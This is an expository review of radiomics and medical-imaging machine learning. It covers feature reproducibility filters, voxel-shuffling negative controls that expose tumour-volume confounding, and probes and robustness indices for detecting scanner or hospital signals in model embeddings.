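Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each model explains. The filter raised it from 3 to 18 percent for the support vector model and lowered it from 19 to 11 percent for the random forest, though the drop was not statistically significant. With the filter, the support vector model did only about as well as the random forest did with all the features, so someone free to choose either model would have gained nothing by filtering.

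The difference probably comes from how the models use their inputs. A support vector model typically compares patients on all features at once, so a large shift in one feature can make every new patient look unlike anyone in the training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits patients on one feature at a time. A shift in one feature affects only the splits that use it, and no tree can predict a value outside the range in its training data.

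### When the discarded features predict better

In *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2025) also trained models on the features that a reproducibility filter would remove. He used four public datasets, with neighbouring slices standing in for a repeat scan. For each tumour, he computed 1,015 features from the slice 3 mm above the one with the largest outline and checked their agreement with the same features from the slice 3 mm below it. He then trained random forests on all features, on the reproducible ones and on the non-reproducible ones. He varied the CCC cut-off for reproducibility from 0.60 to 0.95 and repeated the experiment at each value with 100 random splits into training and test patients.

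| Tumours | Patients | Result, by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal liver metastases (CT) | 70 | Reproducible features did best |
| Desmoid tumours and sarcomas (MRI) | 190 | Discarded features beat reproducible ones, most clearly near a cut-off of 0.75 |
| Stromal and similar abdominal tumours (CT) | 238 | Discarded features beat reproducible ones up to a cut-off of about 0.92 |
| Lipomas and liposarcomas (MRI) | 113 | Discarded features did worse than reproducible ones |

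Only for the liver metastases, the smallest dataset, did the filter beat simply using everything.

This result has two limitations. First, slices 6 mm apart show different tissue, so a feature can fail the check because the tumour varies from top to bottom. This differs from changing with the scanner and may not be a fault in the feature. Second, as Demircioğlu acknowledges, the test patients came from the same distribution as the training patients. The filter is meant to protect a model when conditions change, and this experiment didn't test that. The scans also came from mixed protocols, with slices from 1 to 10 mm thick in the desmoid set. If thickness correlated with the diagnosis, a feature that tracked thickness would have helped predict the diagnosis in the test patients too.

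The experiment does refute the stronger claim that a feature must be reproducible to be useful for prediction.

### Studies in which the filter helped

*Establishment of a CT-based radiomic feature robustness databank for OPC patients* describes a way to estimate repeatability without rescanning patients. The researchers took existing CT scans of throat cancers, shifted and rotated them in software, added noise, altered the outlines and recomputed the features. Of 1,395 intensity and texture features, 470 had a mean ICC above 0.9. The researchers then built six models to predict how long patients live without the cancer returning or spreading. One model used no ICC filter, and the others used ICC cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9. Each model used five features. In two cohorts from other institutions, filtered models had a higher C-index than the unfiltered one, and a smaller gap between training and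 external scores.

The gap is a weak measure by itself, because a model that guesses everywhere has no gap. It was smallest at the loosest cut-off, 0.5, where all five features were versions of "energy", the sum of the squared brightness values inside the outline. Energy increases with the number of voxels, so that model may largely have measured tumour size. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same data for the ICCs and the survival models is somewhat circular. This is probably a smaller problem, because the ICCs don't depend on who survived.

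*Impact of Field-of-view Zooming and Segmentation Batches on Radiomics Features Reproducibility* (Bagheri, Hajianfar and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains. The task was to sort patients into four diagnoses using images of how a radioactive tracer spreads through the thyroid. At one centre, 531 patients had images at two zoom levels. Only 49 percent of features reached an ICC of 0.80 between the two zoom levels, while 96 percent did when the same physician outlined the thyroid twice. Using only the features that passed both checks raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.69 at a second centre and from 0.57 to 0.71 at a third.

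Those figures probably overstate the benefit of robust features. The researchers tried 21 combinations of feature selector and classifier, picked the ones that scored highest on the external data with robust features, and compared each with the same combination on all features. This selection favors combinations that scored well with robust features partly by chance. The tiny p-values don't rule this out, because they come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same patients, and more resampling can shrink a p-value without adding any patients.

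A filter can also change a model's errors without making it better at telling patients apart. Hosseini, Hajianfar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust vs. Non-robust radiomic features*, moved a lung phantom to imitate breathing and kept the features that stayed stable. In 126 lung cancer patients from a single centre, the filter raised sensitivity in most comparisons but slightly lowered AUC and accuracy. Sensitivity probably rose only because the filtered models classified more patients as positive.

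### Fruit under five kinds of MRI

The clearest demonstration of the filter's purpose is *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (2025), in which Khan, Bernatz and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to tell kiwis, limes, apples and onions apart in MRI scans of 16 pieces of produce. They used five sequences, which are programs of radio pulses that determine which tissues look bright. Earlier work had found that 8 of the 107 features were stable in all five sequences, and between 27 and 84 were stable within any one.

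When Khan and colleagues trained models on one sequence and tested them on a very different one, models with the eight features had an F1 score of about 0.86. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Models with all 107 features scored 0.29, close to the 0.25 or so expected from guessing among four equally common fruits. Training the eight-feature models on four sequences instead of one also reduced their average performance loss under changed conditions from 31 percent to 11 percent.

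The published version, *Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026), adds that the three feature sets performed about equally when conditions stayed the same. The stable features did better only when conditions changed, a situation that Demircioğlu's experiment did not test.

But this test was unusually easy for the filter, because the eight features were the ones already known to be stable across all five sequences, including those in the test. A hospital can't measure stability on a scanner it hasn't bought yet. Even with this advantage, models trained on the weakest sequence scored only 0.30 to 0.41 with the eight features when the outlines changed too.

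The two versions disagree about calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The formula sorts predictions by confidence into groups $B_m$ and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups. Khan and colleagues reported a stable error of about 0.12 and attributed it to the type of model. Under severe shifts, they reported an error below 0.15 with the eight features and 0.25 to 0.30 with all the features. The 2026 version reports errors of up to 0.4 when sequence and outline change together, and describes calibration as far more vulnerable than accuracy. A model with an error of 0.4 could be 90 percent confident but right half the time, so a doctor could not rely on its confidence to tell whether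 it had failed under a new protocol. Adding variation to the training features improved calibration more consistently than rescaling the model's confidence afterward, though its effect on accuracy was mixed. Because they had only 16 objects, the researchers present these results as a source of hypotheses for clinical studies.

### Stable features and informative features

Much of the disagreement comes from treating stability as a sign of relevance. In Demircioğlu's example, a patient's shoe size is perfectly reproducible but carries no information about a tumour. A relevant feature can also be poorly reproducible. Suppose one feature has a true correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and an ICC of 0.5, and another has a true correlation of 0.2 and an ICC of 0.95. By the square-root rule above, their observed correlations are about 0.42 and 0.19. An ICC cut-off of 0.75 keeps the second feature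 and discards the first, even though the first is the better predictor despite its noise.

Peoples, Hamghalam and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features in Variable Slice Thickness Contrast Enhanced CT*, measured reproducibility and prognostic value separately. They reconstructed the scans of 81 patients with liver metastases at three slice thicknesses to calculate each feature's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), then tested how well each feature predicted survival in 197 other patients. Features of the surrounding liver were less reproducible than those of the tumour, but the best single predictor came from the liver, with a C-index of 0.618.

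They also tested the filter in models, using eight methods of computing the features. The best model had no filter and a C-index of 0.630. Pooling the features from all eight methods and requiring a CCC of at least 0.85 gave 0.629. For most single methods the filter made little difference, and for three it made the models worse. It helped with the pooled set, which had many more features to choose from. The filtered models also fitted their training data slightly less closely, which suggests less overfitting. These were cross-validation results from one hospital, so they can't show how the models would perform elsewhere.

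Features that are unstable individually can also be reliable in combination. Demircioğlu illustrates this with an elephant that wanders between the rooms of a house. Suppose half of all houses contain one elephant, which is equally likely to be in any of three rooms at each visit. Each room's CCC between two visits is then only 0.2, so a filter would discard all three rooms, but their sum always shows whether the house has an elephant. Similarly, if a patient lies slightly differently, the tumour's area on every slice may change while the sum of the areas, which gives the volume, hardly does.

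Combining correlated features can even cancel a scanner's effect. The earlier texture feature had a variance of 4 between patients and 5 between scanners. Suppose there is no noise, and the same feature measured in healthy muscle contains only the scanner's offset. Across scanners, the tumour feature then has an ICC of 4/9, or 0.44, and the muscle feature has an ICC of 0. Both fail any usual cut-off, but subtracting the muscle feature from the tumour feature recovers the patient's level exactly. A model can learn to do this only if its training scans come from several scanners, because the offset never varies on a single machine. The model could also use the muscle feature to recognize the scanner, which would make that feature a shortcut.

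Because of the same correlations, many different sets of features can predict equally well, so it is hard to tell what a successful model has detected. According to *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics*, this is why predictive features often don't correspond to biomarkers.

The ICC cut-off adds more uncertainty. *Radiomics-machine learning model for predicting invasiveness of subcentimeter subsolid lung adenocarcinoma* kept 365 of 2,264 features (16 percent) at a cut-off of about 0.75. *Development and internal validation of CTA-based radiomics models*, a study of torn arteries in the brain, kept 722 of 851 (85 percent) at about the same cut-off. The lung study based its ICCs on 30 patients. With two measurements per patient, an ICC of 0.80 from a sample of that size has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.90, which spans most of the cut-offs in use. Many features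 near the cut-off would therefore pass in one sample of patients and fail in another.

### When to use the filter

Filtering features by repeatability helps most when all the training scans come from one scanner and the model will be used on others, because the training data then can't show which features will shift. A repeat study can, but only if it varies whatever will vary in use, in the same kind of tissue. If the next hospital uses a sharper reconstruction kernel, the researchers need the same scans reconstructed with a sharper kernel. Outlining the same region a second time won't show which features the kernel changes.

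The case for filtering features by repeatability is weaker when the training scans come from several hospitals, because the model can learn which combinations of features hold up across them. It makes more sense then to treat the cut-off as a setting to tune, train with and without the filter, and choose between the two models using scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. The final test needs scans from yet another hospital, or the result will look better than it should, as it probably did in the thyroid study. A support vector model, or any other model that weighs all its inputs together, can gain more from the filter than a random forest can.

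Passing the repeatability filter is not evidence that a feature describes the disease. Tumour volume passes easily, so a model that measures only size would pass at any commonly used cut-off.

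## Negative controls that destroy the supposed signal

A negative control destroys the information a model supposedly uses, then tests whether the model's score drops. This can catch a model that only measures tumour size, because its score will barely drop. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) gives a simple example for microscope slides, in which a cancer detector is trained only on background that contains no tissue. The detector should do badly. If it does well, something other than the tissue reveals the diagnosis, such as the slide scanner or the hospital that supplied the slide.

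In radiomics the supposed signal is usually the texture inside the tumour, and the simplest way to destroy it is to shuffle the voxels. The tester keeps the radiologist's outline, moves the brightness values inside it to random positions, recomputes every feature and runs the model again. The tester also fits a model to tumour volume alone. If the original model predicts no better on the real images than on the shuffled ones, and no better than the volume model, there is no evidence that texture helps.

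### What a shuffle removes

Take the sixteen grey levels from the small grid used earlier to calculate contrast, and arrange them so that similar values lie together, as they tend to in real tissue:

```
1  1  1  1
2  2  2  2
2  3  3  3
3  4  4  4
```

The horizontal contrast of this grid is 2/12, or 0.17. After a random shuffle it averages about 2.4, because neighbours are no more alike than any other two pixels. The mean, the variance and every other intensity feature stay the same, since they don't depend on where a pixel lies. Shuffling inside the tumour therefore tests only whether the arrangement of the voxels matters. To test brightness as well, the tester has to use values from outside the tumour or make them up.

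| What the tester randomizes | What remains | What an unchanged score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Order of voxels inside the tumour | Size, shape, the tumour's brightness values, surroundings | The model does not need the texture |
| Order of voxels outside the tumour | The tumour itself | The model does not need the surroundings |
| Order of voxels in the whole image | Size, shape, the image's overall brightness values | Size and shape may be enough |
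| Values inside the tumour, replaced with random numbers | Size, shape, surroundings | The model needs neither the texture nor the brightness of the tumour |

Shuffling the surroundings is mainly useful for neural networks, because a radiomic feature computed inside the outline barely depends on what surrounds it. Shuffling the whole image preserves the overall distribution of brightness, which can differ between scanners, so a model could still identify the site.

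The tester can keep the model's original weights or refit it to the shuffled features. Keeping the weights shows whether this particular model depends on texture. Refitting shows whether the shuffled features contain enough information for some model to do equally well.

### The signature that tracked volume

The best-known use of this control concerns a radiomic signature that Aerts and colleagues published in 2014. They computed intensity, shape and texture features from CT scans of patients with lung or head and neck cancer, and combined four features into a score that predicted survival and correlated with patterns of gene expression. *Computational Approaches in Theranostics*, a review of computational methods in cancer, describes the signature as capturing heterogeneity within the tumour, and as a general prognostic phenotype that might apply to other cancers. If so, a routine scan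 could provide information about a tumour's biology that would otherwise require a biopsy.

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, refitted the model and put it through the controls. Aerts was one of the co-authors. They reported these C-indices:

| Input | C-index |
|---|---|
| Original images, external validation | 0.64 |
| Randomized intensities, head and neck cancer | 0.64 |
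| Randomized intensities, lung cancer | 0.60 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

Volume correlated strongly with three of the four features, so the equal scores of 0.64 are unlikely to be a coincidence. The scores alone wouldn't prove that the two models use the same information, because unrelated predictors can perform equally well. Welch and colleagues concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume and that the intensity and texture values did not matter for prognosis.

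The conclusion about texture may be slightly too strong. With one or two hundred patients, a C-index is typically uncertain by several hundredths, so a small contribution from texture could go undetected. Still, a measure of heterogeneity should perform noticeably worse when the heterogeneity is removed.

Volume would also explain why the signature worked in two cancers, since patients with larger tumours tend to do worse in both. More speculatively, it could account for some of the correlation with gene expression, if fast-growing tumours tend to be large.

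### How a texture formula can measure size

The four features were energy, compactness, grey-level non-uniformity, and grey-level non-uniformity computed after a filter that picks out fine detail. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness values:

$$\text{energy} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k^2 = N \times \text{mean of } x^2$$

where $N$ is the number of voxels. The name suggests something about the tissue, but the formula multiplies a property of the tissue by the size of the region.

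Grey-level non-uniformity is less obvious. The program first looks for runs, which are unbroken rows of voxels with the same grey level. If $R_i$ is the number of runs at level $i$ and $R$ is the total number of runs, then

$$\text{non-uniformity} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i R_i^2 = R \sum_i \left(\frac{R_i}{R}\right)^2.$$

The sum on the right measures how unevenly the runs are spread over the grey levels. The factor $R$ in front of it is the number of runs, which is higher in a larger tumour.

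The original grid of sixteen pixels shows the effect. It has 14 horizontal runs, with 4, 4, 3 and 3 at the four levels, which gives a non-uniformity of 50/14, or 3.57. Now put a second copy of the grid underneath the first. The tissue is the same and there is simply twice as much of it:

| Feature (horizontal direction) | One grid | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 108 | 216 |
| Grey-level non-uniformity | 3.57 | 7.14 |
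| Contrast | 2.67 | 2.67 |

When the number of voxels doubles, energy and non-uniformity also double, but contrast stays the same because it is an average. A tumour twice as wide has eight times as many voxels, so its energy and non-uniformity would be about eight times as high even if the tissue were identical. Few differences in tissue have as large an effect. Compactness, the remaining feature, relates volume to surface area and does not change if a tumour grows while keeping its shape.

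BHKLab's *Usage Guide* for a program that automates negative controls includes an example survival signature made of these same four features. The weights on energy and both non-uniformity features are positive, so predicted risk rises with size even when the tissue stays the same.

The formula also explains how a shuffle can change the features without changing the score. Shuffling smooth tissue breaks long runs into short ones, which raises non-uniformity. For example, non-uniformity is 1.67 in the sorted grid above and 3.57 in the original grid, which is one possible shuffle of the same pixels. But if non-uniformity roughly doubles in every patient, the patients stay in the same order, so the C-index, which depends only on that order, does not change.

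Other features have the same problem, but it is harder to see. In *Volume confounded variables*, a question on the forum for the imaging program 3D Slicer, Martin asked about coarseness, a texture feature whose predictions seemed "suspiciously good". Someone suggested in reply that he test it on synthetic regions with the same texture and increasing size. Coarseness is the reciprocal of a sum over voxels, so it tends to fall as the region grows.

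Dividing energy by the number of voxels, or non-uniformity by the number of runs, removes the direct dependence on size. Jensen, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried a more general correction on ten scans of a cup of salt solution. They converted the scans into feature maps with a fixed voxel size, so that the size of the outlined region would no longer distort the result. A uniform liquid is a good test object because any systematic change with the size of the region must come from the measurement.

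These corrections can't remove every link between texture and size, and some of the links are real. Large tumours often have dead tissue at the centre, so they look more uneven than small ones. A correlation with volume is therefore a reason to test a feature further, but the feature may still measure something besides volume.

### Why deleting the volume feature is not enough

A model that leaves out volume can still recover most of the same information from correlated features. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume-confounding effects in radiomics*, Traverso, Kazmierski and colleagues computed 841 features from public scans of lung and head-and-neck cancers. More than 80 percent of the features had large correlations with one another.

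Shuffling voxels can help identify proxy features before anyone trains a model. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020), which used an MRI phantom of the pelvis, looked for features that seemed robust only because they measured shape. The researchers flagged every intensity or texture feature whose rank correlation with a shape feature was above 0.8, then shuffled the voxels and calculated the ICC between each feature's original and shuffled values. Features that were both strongly correlated with shape and nearly unaffected by the shuffle were candidates for exclusion.

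This screen can miss some features because the study used the absolute-agreement form of the ICC, which falls even when values change consistently across images. A non-uniformity feature that doubled in every shuffled image would get a low ICC and stay in the model, even though it still tracked size. Comparing the rank order of the subjects before and after the shuffle would catch it.

### Image models that do better than volume

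Some radiomics models do capture more than size. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) compared its models for detecting liver scarring with a model given only the volume of the outlined region. Volume carried some information, but the full set of features carried considerably more. The researchers also trained models on each image's pixel spacing alone, which is a useful extra baseline because spacing depends on how wide an area the operator chose to image, and so partly on the patient's size.

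*A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test, a competition to predict survival using data from 2,552 head and neck cancer patients at one cancer centre in Toronto. Participants trained models on data from the earlier patients and submitted predictions for the later ones without seeing their outcomes. According to the journal version, *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2023), the test set had 750 patients, and the organizers prepared baselines that used only volume, only standard clinical factors, or a selection from 1,316 handcrafted features.

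Four of the twelve entries show the pattern best. The AUC is for death within two years:

| Entry | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical records and tumour volume (winner) | 0.823 | 0.777–0.866 |
| Clinical records only, same type of model | 0.798 | 0.748–0.845 |
| Images only, 3D neural network | 0.766 | 0.718–0.811 |
| Images only, handcrafted features | 0.716 | 0.655–0.772 |

The predictions from handcrafted features had a rank correlation with tumour volume of 0.85, and those from the organizers' handcrafted baseline 0.79. Both models seem to have ranked patients largely by tumour size. Two of the three image-only neural networks also had correlations above 0.5. But the best of the three, shown in the table, had a correlation of only 0.22 and predicted survival better than volume alone did.

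That network is a reason not to dismiss all image-based prognosis, because it predicted survival from something in the scans other than tumour volume. It's harder to say what that was. The network received a wider view of the surroundings as well as a close-up of the tumour, so it could have used affected lymph nodes, the patient's build or signs of earlier treatment. All the patients came from one centre, so recognizing the hospital can't have helped, although the network could have recognized individual scanners. It also scored below every entry that used only clinical records, so a hospital with good records might gain little from it.

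Another pair of entries used the same type of model with clinical records. The one that added volume had an AUC of 0.816, and the one that added handcrafted features had an AUC of 0.808. These results suggest that a large set of handcrafted features offered no advantage over a single volume measurement. Kazmierski and colleagues take them as a sign that radiomic features reduced performance, but the difference is much too small to support that.

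A low correlation with volume is also weaker evidence than it looks. The winning model's predictions had a correlation below 0.5 with volume even though volume was one of its inputs, because the clinical records also influenced them. A more direct check is to compare only patients whose tumours are about the same size. A model that measures only size would then score near the chance level of 0.5, as the hospital detector in the earlier example did within each hospital.

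### Shuffled images and neural networks

BHKLab, the research group that hosts the competition's code, also developed READII-2-ROQC, the program described in its guide. A user specifies which region to randomize, how to randomize it and whether to crop the image first. The program generates the control images, extracts features from the originals and the controls, and can then apply a saved signature to each. BHKLab's *Data Sources* lists the scans of 422 lung cancer patients that Aerts and colleagues released, two head and neck collections of 137 and 3,346 patients, and a phantom dataset.

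A neural network can infer a tumour's size without a formula for volume. If every input covers 50 mm of the body, a larger tumour fills more of it. If the software instead crops tightly around each tumour and rescales the result to a standard number of voxels, all tumours fill the frame, but small ones look blurrier because the software enlarges them more. A classifier could estimate size from the blur.

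Shuffling can also mislead when the model is a neural network. Handcrafted features always use the radiologist's outline, but many networks receive only the image. Shuffling the voxels inside the tumour produces a patch of static with a sharp edge, which makes the outline visible in the image. A classifier refitted to the shuffled images could then pick up the tumour's volume more easily than before, so a good score would be little evidence of whether the original embeddings contained volume. Shuffling the whole image avoids this problem but also erases the visible extent of the tumour, so a model that relied on size would probably fail too. It is therefore worth training a probe to predict volume directly from the original embeddings.

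The static produced by shuffling is also unlike anything in a network's training data, so if the score drops, the network may have needed the texture, or the strange input may have disrupted everything else it computes. Erasing the lesion has the same drawback. Handcrafted models can be affected too. The shuffle raised the contrast of the small grid about fourteenfold, and a model with fixed weights can give absurd predictions that far outside its usual range. A stable score is therefore easier to interpret than a drop. A gentler control would fill the outline with tissue from another patient's tumour, which keeps the texture realistic but breaks its connection with the outcome.

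### When volume is the right answer

A model that tracks tumour volume can still make good predictions. Doctors already use tumour size in staging, and the competition winner used it openly. Volume is also fairly stable across scanners, so a model that relies on it doesn't fail at a new hospital the way one that relies on a scanner artefact would. But the claim that the model measures heterogeneity is wrong, and there is much less reason to compute hundreds of features, since anyone with the tumour outline can calculate its volume.

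Tumour volume can't separate patients whose tumours are about the same size, such as people with small nodules found in screening, and its measured value changes if another hospital outlines tumours more generously. If a study reports only its full model's score, readers can't see these weaknesses or where the prediction comes from.

The fair comparison for a new image feature is with a model that already uses both volume and the usual clinical information. In the head and neck competition, adding volume to the clinical records raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.823, so a new feature would have to improve on 0.823.

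## Checking whether a representation identifies the scanner

Testers can check directly whether a model picks up tumour volume, because they can compute the volume from the tumour's outline. No such formula identifies the scanner, so they usually train a probe to predict the site from the features or embeddings. If the probe succeeds on new patients, a disease model could pick up the same information.

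The tester runs every scan through the model without changing its weights and saves the embeddings. The tester then splits the patients into a training group and a test group, with every site present in both, trains a logistic regression to predict the site from the training group's embeddings, and scores it on the test group. The same steps work for a table of radiomic features. For comparison, the tester also trains logistic regressions to predict clinical attributes, such as sex or diagnosis.

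### Correcting for chance

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison. Guessing gives 1/6 with six sites but 1/2 with two sexes, and if one hospital supplied most of the scans, a probe could score well by always naming it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the categories, solves the second problem. To solve the first, Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, rescales it:

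$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{balanced accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of categories. A probe that only guesses scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.52 for six sites but only 0.20 for sex. For age, which is a number, Rahbar reports $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains.

### Untrained networks identify the site too

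Rahbar probed three brain-MRI networks with the same architecture. One came pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another came pretrained on CT scans, and the third had random weights and no training at all. The test scans came from two collections for autism research: ABIDE-I, with 546 people at six sites, and six different sites from ABIDE-II. The site scores at the deepest layer were:

| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
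|---|---|---|
| Brain-pretrained network | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| CT-pretrained network | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Raw image, 12 voxels a side | 0.95 | not tested |

The network scores are averages over 50 random splits, while the raw-image score comes from one split of 331 people. No clinical or demographic attribute scored above 0.41 on ABIDE-I or 0.55 on ABIDE-II at any of the five depths Rahbar tested.

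The high probe score in the first row does not by itself show that pretraining taught the network to recognize scanners. The network may have learned the attribute in pretraining, its architecture may preserve the attribute even without training, or the attribute may already be plain in the input. Rahbar recommends two controls to tell these explanations apart. The first runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as high, pretraining was not needed. The second runs the probe on the raw input to check whether the network was needed at all. In this case, neither pretraining nor the network was needed to identify the scanner.

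Welcome results, such as a probe that predicts a diagnosis, need the same controls. Rahbar compared the pretrained networks with the untrained one on sex, age and diagnosis at every depth, and found pretraining ahead by at least 0.05 in only one of 30 comparisons, down from five on a single split. The largest single-split gap, a diagnosis score of 0.24 against 0.08, shrank to about 0.02 when averaged over 50 splits. But all three networks predicted the clinical attributes poorly, so this comparison could have missed a real benefit.

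The shrunken image also hints at what the probe detects. Each voxel covers about 14 mm, which averages away most of the noise and fine texture that a reconstruction setting alters. The image keeps overall brightness, the contrast between large regions and the position of the head. Rahbar did not align the heads or remove the skull, so part of the signal may come from how each site positions people in the scanner.

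Sites also recruit different kinds of people. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings left at least 95 percent of the site score, but unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved during the scan, could still contribute. Only scanning the same people at several sites would separate these differences from the effects of the scanner.

### What removing the site directions costs

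If a linear probe can find the site, a tester can delete the direction it relies on. For an embedding $z$ and a direction $w$ of length 1, the corrected embedding is

$$z' = z - (w \cdot z)\,w.$$

Deleting one direction may leave the site predictable from another, so the tester trains a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats. This procedure, called iterative null-space projection, lowered the site score at the last layer from 0.94 to 0.07 in Rahbar's experiment.

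The deletion did not harm classification. At sites left out of training, balanced accuracy for sex rose from 0.58 to 0.63, though the gain was not statistically significant. The embeddings contained little clinical information to begin with, so the deletion could not have removed much of it.

For segmentation, however, in which a network labels each voxel with a brain structure, Rahbar found that deleting the site directions at all five stages of the network lowered the Dice score from 0.84 to 0.18. This score measures the overlap between predicted and reference labels, and 1 is perfect. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83, so the site directions must also have carried anatomical information. Deleting the site directions left the labels for the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, almost entirely wrong, but lowered the score for cerebral white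 matter only from 0.89 to 0.79.

### Hospitals in pathology slides

Pathology has the same problem, because laboratories cut, stain and digitize tissue differently, and these differences are visible in the slides. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, PathoROB, from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They tested 20 foundation models on it and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one example, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

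The benchmark's main measure, the robustness index, compares the influence of the hospital with that of the tissue. For each patch, the tester finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space and counts two kinds. $SO$ is the number with the same tissue class from another hospital, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same hospital. Summed over all patches,

$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{\sum SO}{\sum (SO + OS)}.$$

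Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten neighbours: six tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, and one normal patch from A. The first six don't count, because either the shared tissue type or the shared hospital could explain why they are close. Three of the other four match the patch's tissue type, so the index is 0.75. An index of 1 would mean that every counted neighbour shares the patch's tissue type, and 0 would mean that every one shares its hospital instead. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher.

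These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier paper that introduced the name, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025). Its figures are the number of neighbours of the same class divided by the number from the same centre, a ratio that can exceed 1. Of the ten models in that paper, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

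When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues also checked which centres had supplied the neighbours responsible. With five centres, about a fifth of these neighbours would be expected to come from the same centre as the misclassified patch by chance. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it connects the centre to actual mistakes, though only for classifiers that compare neighbours.

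Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness in the PathoROB index. On Camelyon, one of the benchmark's datasets, they used 11 neighbours per patch, and between 10 and 46 percent of patches had any neighbour that counted, depending on the model. The index therefore scores each model on a different, often small, subset. Their alternative looks outward from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each kind, and compares the average distances:

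$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means that the same tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. These are some of the results on Camelyon, where the two accuracies come from probes that also use nearest neighbours:

| Model | Tissue accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 |
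| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.03 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 |
| DINOv2-B (not a pathology model) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognize tumour equally well, but their embeddings have very different structures. A margin of −0.44 means that different tissue from the same hospital is about 0.39 times as far away as the same tissue from another hospital, while a margin of 0.20 means it is 1.5 times as far away. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary images, still identified the hospital 91 percent of the time. This fits Rahbar's finding that much of the site signal is present before any specialized training.

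Across the 20 pathology models, hospital accuracy and the median margin had a rank correlation of −0.94. The small difference between 95 and 100 percent accuracy separated the best models from the worst. Even for Virchow2, 13 percent of patches had a margin of zero or below.

### When each dataset encodes the same thing differently

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested whether models fail at new hospitals because their embeddings identify the old ones. Using 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets, they compared eight representations, from a list of 26 simple image statistics to large foundation models. Probes predicted the source dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 by chance. Probes using only the simple statistics reached 0.92.

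The researchers then trained probes to recognize the MRI sequence, the program of radio pulses used to make a scan. Within a dataset, the probes' accuracy was 0.84 to 0.97. When the researchers trained them on 16 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.72.

3DINO, a network pretrained on a broad mix of medical scans, scored highest both at identifying the dataset (0.95) and at transfer (0.72). If dataset information caused the failure, the representations that identified datasets best should have transferred worst. The same network with random weights scored 0.79 and 0.50, so pretraining can add site information and also make a representation more useful. Rahbar saw neither effect in the two pretrained networks of that study.

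Luu and Tuchinov's explanation is that each dataset encodes the sequence along a different direction. Imagine embeddings with only two numbers, and two common sequences called T1 and T2:

| Dataset | T1 scans | T2 scans |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (5, −1) | (5, 1) |

A probe can separate the sequences perfectly within either dataset, but one trained on the first dataset uses only the first number. That number is 5 for every scan in the second dataset, so the probe classifies them all as T2. Subtracting each dataset's mean doesn't help, because the first number then becomes 0 for every scan in the second dataset. Deleting the dataset signal is worse, because the datasets differ in their average first number, and removing that number removes everything that distinguished T1 from T2 in the first dataset.

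The real embeddings behaved similarly. The probe transferred better to datasets whose sequence directions agreed with those of the training datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Subtracting means made no significant difference. The researchers also tried four ways of removing the dataset signal from all eight representations, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved transfer. One method, LEACE, lowered the network representations' sequence accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by at most 0.05. This also undermines Rahbar's explanation that removal brought no gain because the embeddings contained too little clinical information. Here, removal failed even though the sequence was clearly present.

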